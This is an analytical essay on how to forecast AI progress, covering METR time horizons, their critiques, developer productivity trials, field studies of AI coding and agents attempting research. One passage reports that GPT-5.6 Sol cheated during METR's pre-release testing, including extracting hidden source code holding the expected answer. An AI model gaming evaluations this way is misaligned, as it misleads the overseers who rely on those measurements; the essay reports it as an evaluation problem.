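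Small failure rates also compound. If an agent has a 97.6% chance of getting each task right and its failures are independent, it has a 62% chance of getting 20 in a row right. At 72.6%, it has a 20% chance of getting five in a row right. Real failures tend to cluster on difficult tasks, so these figures are only illustrations.

Asterisk's joint essay adds that a system can do well on average but behave far worse than any human in its worst cases. Both teams expect AI to become dependable enough wherever people can easily check its work, but neither rules out that it will still be unfit for high-assurance uses in 2029.

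Narayanan thinks that this gap, along with security, cost and missing context, explains why dependable agents didn't arrive soon after GPT-4, when many people had expected them. In 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would close it. Cotra replied that it is misleading to describe capabilities as already excellent, with companies having to improve slowly from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%. She thinks models are already superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, and could close much of the gap at once if they learned to notice and correct their own errors.

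The arithmetic supports her, given her premise. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step job 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it completes the job 90% of the time, even though its first attempt at each step is no more accurate.

An agent can check for mistakes with a proof checker in mathematics and with tests in programming. When it plans a wedding, it has no similar tool to show that it has misunderstood what the couple want, and it may check its work against the same misunderstanding. Narayanan's game of rock-paper-scissors is a small example, in which the model explained its defeats without noticing that the game was unfair.

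Some of the evidence from ARC-AGI-3 favours Cotra. With a different harness that let it write code, Astra built a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened, which is a way of catching its own errors. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more moves even after learning to finish the games. In the run with the highest reasoning setting and OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So understanding and efficiency arrived almost together, as Cotra would predict. In these games, though, the rules never change and the screen shows the result of every move, so an agent gets far more help in noticing errors than it would in most jobs.

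Models can also become more reliable by becoming more capable, without any special skill. In 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath's easier tiers 32 times, and it solved 46% of the problems at least once. By June 2026 Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers. Even allowing for the corrections, Fable 5 solved a larger share of the problems in its scored run than GPT-5 did across all 32. Such gains help with the kinds of problems models have mastered, but they don't show how models behave on the rare cases that worry Narayanan.

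### How one score moves two people differently

Suppose Maya and Tom both think fast and slow progress are equally likely, and they agree on how likely a new model is to get a high score in each case. A new model then gets a high score.

| | If the test is valid | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high score if progress is fast | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a high score if progress is slow | 0.3 | 0.9 |

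On an invalid test, a company can get a high score without fast progress, perhaps by training for the test. Maya is 80% sure that the test is valid, so she puts the probability of a high score under slow progress at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.42. Her belief in fast progress rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.42), or 68%. Tom is only 20% sure that the test is valid, so he puts the probability of a high score under slow progress at 0.78, and his belief in fast progress rises from 50% to 54%. They are now 14 points apart, although they started with the same belief about progress and neither has made a mistake.

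People sometimes even change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that this can be consistent with the rules of probability, though many psychologists used to treat it as a sign of bias. It can happen when a further belief, such as one about the test's validity, affects how people interpret the evidence. Two people who consider only a hypothesis and the evidence can't diverge this way if they agree on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

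Changing one number in the example makes the same high score move Maya and Tom in opposite directions. Suppose companies that are making fast progress have less need to train for the test, so that the chance of a high score, given fast progress and an invalid test, is 0.6 instead of 0.9. Maya's belief in fast progress now rises to 67%, while Tom's falls to 46%, because he takes the score as a slight sign that the company trained for the test to make up for slow progress.

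More scores of the same kind won't make Maya and Tom agree. With the original numbers, and assuming the tests are either all valid or all invalid, a second high score raises Maya's probability of fast progress to 78% and Tom's to 55%. Tom will never go above 56%, however many high scores follow, because he would expect the same scores from invalid tests. They would agree if they learned for certain whether the tests are valid. Both would give fast progress at least 75% if the tests were valid and return to 50% if they weren't.

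## Measured trends and the several speeds drawn from them

Researchers need a scale that outlasts any one benchmark to measure how fast AI is improving. Tests now saturate within a year or two, and researchers can't compare scores on the replacement with scores on the original. METR designed its time horizons to avoid this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the problem with GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No ordinary test suits both models, but a scale of human working time can include both one-second and eight-hour tasks.

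### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It uses tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project beforehand. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

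A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

METR's first estimates were that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, would succeed at 50% of 289-minute tasks and 80% of 27-minute tasks. On the curve through those two points, the odds of success multiply by 1.5 each time the task length halves, reaching 1.5 to 1 (60%) at 145 minutes and 2.25 to 1 (69%) at 72 minutes.

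GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling covers the same vertical distance. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon is doubling at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time.

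### One series, three doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists the readings up to February 2026. The last two rows of the table come from METR's later evaluations.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
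| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on the scoring |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has few left. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

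When METR (2026) released that enlarged set in January, it fitted lines to models from three starting dates. The last two columns below are calculated from its doubling times, counting a working year as about 2,000 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.5 years |
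| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.7 years |

One person can say that time horizons double every six or seven months, another can say every three, and both can be quoting METR correctly. They disagree only if they are forecasting, because they then have to choose which past trend will continue. The 196-day figure includes recent models, whose horizons grew faster, so the pace before 2024 was presumably slower than that.

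The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates the recent trend at roughly tenfold growth a year but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that companies can't keep increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, as quickly as they have lately. They could increase it very quickly while it was a small part of their total computing power, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total.

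Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also shows faster progress since 2024. Epoch jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Jaeho Lee of Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It later put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

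Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, fourteen points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and the slower growth before April 2024 is a doubling about every eight months. This makes it less likely that the speed-up after 2024 is an accident of METR's choice of tasks. It doesn't independently confirm METR's figures, though, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR measured.

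The index has the same validity problems as the benchmarks in it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How a gap in level becomes a delay

Suppose two people agree about the trend, but one thinks that METR's horizons are ten times too long. That sounds like a serious disagreement about what AI can do. On a steady exponential, though, a tenfold gap closes after a fixed number of doublings, so the two only disagree about when AI will reach any given level. If one estimate is *k* times the other, then

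delay = doubling time × log₂ *k*

For *k* = 8, log₂ *k* is 3, which means three doublings. At four months per doubling, the more cautious person expects everything to happen a year later.

The formula helps answer a common complaint about METR's graph, that a 50% success rate is a strange standard. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised how carefully METR had built its tasks but thought the whole exercise rested on a flawed premise. He objected to measuring difficulty by human time and to giving a model credit for a level at which it fails half the time. METR replies that it also publishes 80% horizons and that they grow at a very similar rate. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. Someone who insists on 80% should therefore expect each milestone about 14 months later if horizons double every four months, or 24 months later if they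 double every seven.

But 80% is still far from the reliability Marcus wants. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a rough estimate of about seven seconds, which is more than eleven halvings below its 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If horizons double every four months, models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length almost four years after they reach 50%. If doubling takes seven months, the delay is more than six and a half years. Nobody has checked the curve that far out, and a user who knows which tasks a model always gets right can do much better than the average. Even so, someone could accept METR's trend in full and, based on this calculation, still not expect dependable agents until the 2030s.

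How cheating is scored can matter even more than the success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. When METR excluded them, R&D World reports, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

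METR considers none of these numbers robust. The lowest is probably too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the highest is based on the assumption that it would have solved all of them. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, so one decision about how to score the same runs moves a forecast by 18 months at a four-month doubling time.

| Difference between two estimates | Factor | Doublings | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 7 months |
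|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 at 50% or 80% success | 10.7 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Sol's cheating as success or failure | 24 | 4.6 | 18 months | 32 months |
| Benchmark tasks or OpenAI's own research tasks | 33 | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| Opus 4.5 at 50% or 99% success (extrapolated) | 2,600 | 11.3 | 45 months | 79 months |

The third row comes from Naam, who compared horizons predicted from the index with records of how AI performs on research inside companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam grants that exponential growth closes such gaps, and that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But this holds only if the predicted and real horizons double equally fast, and Naam thinks the real one is growing more slowly.

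If he is right, the formula understates the delay. If benchmark horizons double every four months and horizons on real work every eight, starting 33-fold apart, real work would need 40 months, not 20, to reach today's benchmark level. By then the benchmark horizon would have doubled ten times, and the gap would have grown to about a thousandfold. The dispute is then about whether the two rates are the same, rather than about level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* does report improvement on real tasks, with agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% to 46% between March and October.

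### Which objections affect the rate

METR's critics have found real weaknesses in the data, and the question for each is whether it changes the estimated rate of progress. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so it changes the estimated date at which AI reaches a given level but not the estimated rate of improvement. An error that grows with task length would also distort the rate.

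METR has few long tasks, and its times for them are unreliable. Its January set had 31 long tasks, but people had been timed on only 5 of them, so METR estimated the rest. A programmer who wrote one of the tasks complained in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR listed 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 samples between one and four hours in the original set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the curve.

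METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. To test how much this matters, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for tasks that only a few people had attempted, failed attempts, and tasks that no one had finished. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to a delay of about five months.

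The reanalysis couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the measured growth rate. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If so, its times for long tasks are too short for an ordinary professional, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports, which would support the forecasters who expect fast progress.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed older ones less (METR, 2026), so it slightly lowers the growth rate. In January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He still stands by the core results.

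Marcus's other objection, that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine, has some statistical support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

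This makes some past progress look faster than it was, but it does little to help the sceptics because it mostly affects the period before o1. The leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, with a time horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, with one of 40. From o1 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 18-fold in fourteen months, doubling about every three and a half months. All of that growth was above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. The trend line that starts in 2024 includes some models from the easy stretch, so its doubling time of 89 days may be slightly too short.

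In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. If the group was unusually slow or fast by the same proportion on every task, the times are again off by a constant factor. METR itself thinks its times are too long for someone who already knows the project, and Naam reports an estimate that such a person might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time.

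Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and don't involve other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. If messy work is harder only by a constant factor, performance on it will lag but improve at the same pace. But companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, so performance on tidy tasks may also be improving faster.

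METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the organisation's method to other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or 40 months at a four-month doubling time. But most of these fields also have tests that a computer can grade, so the results don't establish how fast AI is improving at work that depends on judgement.

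METR's latest update is a first attempt at that question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. These show a gap in current ability, and METR will have to give the same tasks to later models to find out whether it is closing.

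### When the difference between two speeds becomes visible

People who disagree about the rate can in principle wait and see who is right. Suppose a forecaster expects horizons to keep doubling every 89 days and a sceptic expects them to double every 196. If both start from the same point, their predictions move apart by 1/89 − 1/196 doublings a day, so the forecaster's predicted horizon is twice the sceptic's after 163 days.

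How soon anyone can tell the two predictions apart depends on how precise the measurements are. For Claude Mythos Preview, the top of METR's interval was about 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings. The two predictions take about 440 days to move that far apart. If the intervals stay equally wide and are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a measurement could begin to count against one of the predictions after about 220 days, but the intervals around the two predictions would overlap until about 440 days. Distinguishing a doubling time of 89 days from one of four months would take roughly twice as long.

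After 440 days, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to about 76 hours on the slow line and 490 hours on the fast one. Both are far above what METR's January tasks can reliably measure, so waiting would not have settled the question. METR needed longer tasks, which are expensive to build and time. Combining results from several models narrows the uncertainty somewhat, but it doesn't remove errors caused by flaws in the tasks, because all the models are tested on the same ones.

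Disagreements about the shape of the trend take even longer to show up. Suppose one person expects a steady doubling every four months. Another thinks AI is starting to speed up its own development, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a third expects each to take 20% less.

| Time to reach | Steady | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
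| 128 hours (3 doublings from 16 hours) | 12 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 2,048 hours (7 doublings) | 28 months | 21 months | 16 months |

After the first three doublings the predictions are only two months apart, too small a gap to detect in measurements this noisy. Four doublings later they are a year apart. Mowshowitz also says in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small changes in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in when things happen. In its original paper, METR compared curves and found that steady exponential growth fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards a fixed date. METR doesn't try fitting a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing and would have to guess the height of the ceiling. These results don't rule out a change in the shape of the curve after 2025.

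### Has the pace doubled since October 2025?

METR published evidence of such a change on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they plotted the scores of every model the company had built, including three that were better than anything it had released. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.) The line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR's best estimate is that progress on easily measured tasks is now about twice as fast as before, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

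That range implies very different rates of growth. A horizon that had been doubling every four months would grow 8-fold in a year without any speed-up. If the speed-up carried over in full, the horizon would grow 15-fold at the low end of the range, 64-fold at METR's central estimate and 512-fold at the high end.

Whether the acceleration appears depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue for one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks that argument fails once internal models are included. A sceptic who relies on public data and a forecaster who trusts METR's account could therefore disagree about how fast progress has been without either misreading their evidence.

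Whether the speed-up is likely to continue depends partly on its cause. METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, which would make further acceleration likely. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. Growth that comes from spending can continue only while the money lasts. Naam also notes that some of Anthropic's earlier gains came from catching up with its competitors.

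Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. The report still had a large effect on forecasters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who had moved his dates later the year before, as saying the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027 after all. It also quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" to support such conclusions. Cotra, who now works at METR and is far more worried than the sceptic, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

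## Trials and field studies of people working with AI

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what AI does alone on prepared tasks. A trial can measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the tool or which tasks they may use it on, so nothing else should differ systematically between the work done with AI and the work done without it. Narayanan told Cotra that he wanted more evidence of this kind, but it takes months to collect, and companies often release a better model before the results appear.

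### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

The best-known trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for nearly every task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025.

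Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI affected the time. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

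Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The team examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability.

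The trial is very useful evidence for sceptics about level and validity. Models that did well on programming tests made skilled programmers slower at their own work, partly because someone had to check the results, as Marcus often points out. The trial also gives reason to doubt users' reports of large gains. Nobody has shown that programmers elsewhere misjudge the effect of AI on their working time by the same ratio, but if they did, a programmer who says that AI halves her working time would be saving only about a quarter of it (0.5 × 1.19 / 0.80 = 0.74).

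People who forecast fast progress can reply that METR chose a setting where AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues themselves warn that AI might greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also predicts that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

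### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

For the returning developers, this looks like a large change in under a year. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals, the old and new results differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,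 and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken.

Most of AI's benefit can go unmeasured in a trial if participants hold back tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If she submits only one of those four tasks along with the other six, the measured saving will be 1 hour out of 14, or 7%. As AI improves, people will hold back more tasks, so the measured benefit could shrink even as the actual benefit grows.

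METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Some people went further and announced an 18% productivity gain, but a practitioner's post, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), rejects that figure as a misreading. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gets about 20% by deliberately favouring high values. That is far from a doubling of output, but no reanalysis can recover data on the developers who did not take part.

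The refusals are evidence that professionals value AI, but not that it makes them faster. Forecasters can argue that professionals wouldn't turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down. However, the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping, and some found work with it less effortful. People may reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

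Leading models already outperform experts in written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and biosecurity researchers worry that the models could teach dangerous skills to beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

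Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect even a large benefit. Even ten successes with AI and five without it would not have been a statistically significant difference.

The intermediate results favour AI slightly. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial does not rule out a small harm or a doubling. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong sequences and materials when participants had to choose DNA fragments. Both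 groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's programmers had barely changed their minds. Perhaps this is because a failed cell culture is obvious, whereas a programmer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

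The trial mainly bears on the validity of test scores. Models that scored at expert level on written tests gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the lab, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The result also fell far short of the smallpox demonstration that could persuade Narayanan to support a pause. But it needn't reassure forecasters, because better models may stop making mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and more practised users may get more out of the same models.

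### More code, fewer finished products

Two field studies cover newer tools and many more people, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so it is harder to tell what AI caused.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company didn't limit what its developers could spend on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2.

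AI probably caused only part of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Only about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. The estimated gain depends heavily on the method. Averaged over all months of AI use, it was 42% in the basic model, but 14% and 18% under two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet. Neither of those two lower estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

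The developers apparently met this target by doing more work rather than, for example, splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But reviewing suffered. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, though that would not reveal defects that surface later.

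Other evidence on whether people review AI-assisted work less is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

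In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an agent writes and edits code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version for people to use. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

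| Output | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With these tools and unattended agents combined, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure includes nothing from the unattended agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of them.

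Some of the rise in commits may reflect enthusiasm, because people often take up a tool when they are about to work hard. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, were making 23% more commits months later. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), a study of 160,000 developers, estimated that AI had raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. That estimate includes people who hadn't taken up the newest tools, so both results can be right.

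Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, both inputs equally important and human effort fixed,

output = (½ *x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the amount of AI-produced work relative to the starting amount. Doubling *x* raises output by 21%, but even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law, from the CSET workshop, also sets a ceiling of this kind.

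These results are a very good illustration of Narayanan and Kapoor's view about AI's effect, since writing code sped up enormously and the later stages much less. Fast-progress forecasters can object that the later stages limit the gains only while people do them. At He and colleagues' company, AI was already reviewing 84% of pull requests by the end. Releases were still increasing gradually when the measurements stopped. Flat app use doesn't show that the new apps are bad, because good ones may take time to attract users. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

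### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Uplift could become less important if agents can do whole projects alone, which matters most for AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for the conference.

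Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but they dropped good ones after small, weak tests and settled on less interesting ones. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after 5. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

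A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in much the same way, so the problem wasn't peculiar to one model or its software. Two projects are a tiny sample, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They published the reviews and most of their records for others to check. They didn't give human researchers the same questions and six days, so we don't know how often capable people would have failed.

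The result concerns how capable the agents are. Sceptics can say that agents have reached only the lower rungs of the CSET report's ladder of research tasks, which starts with engineering. Forecasters can point out that before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, yet the agents fixed all but one of the errors. AI research might also speed up greatly through work with a measurable goal, even if no agent writes a good paper, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

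### Results about models that people no longer use

Hong and colleagues held their last session in August 2025, and their paper is dated February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they nearly tripled in between. Kirgis and colleagues were much quicker, but when they published, they were already planning to repeat the work with Opus 5.

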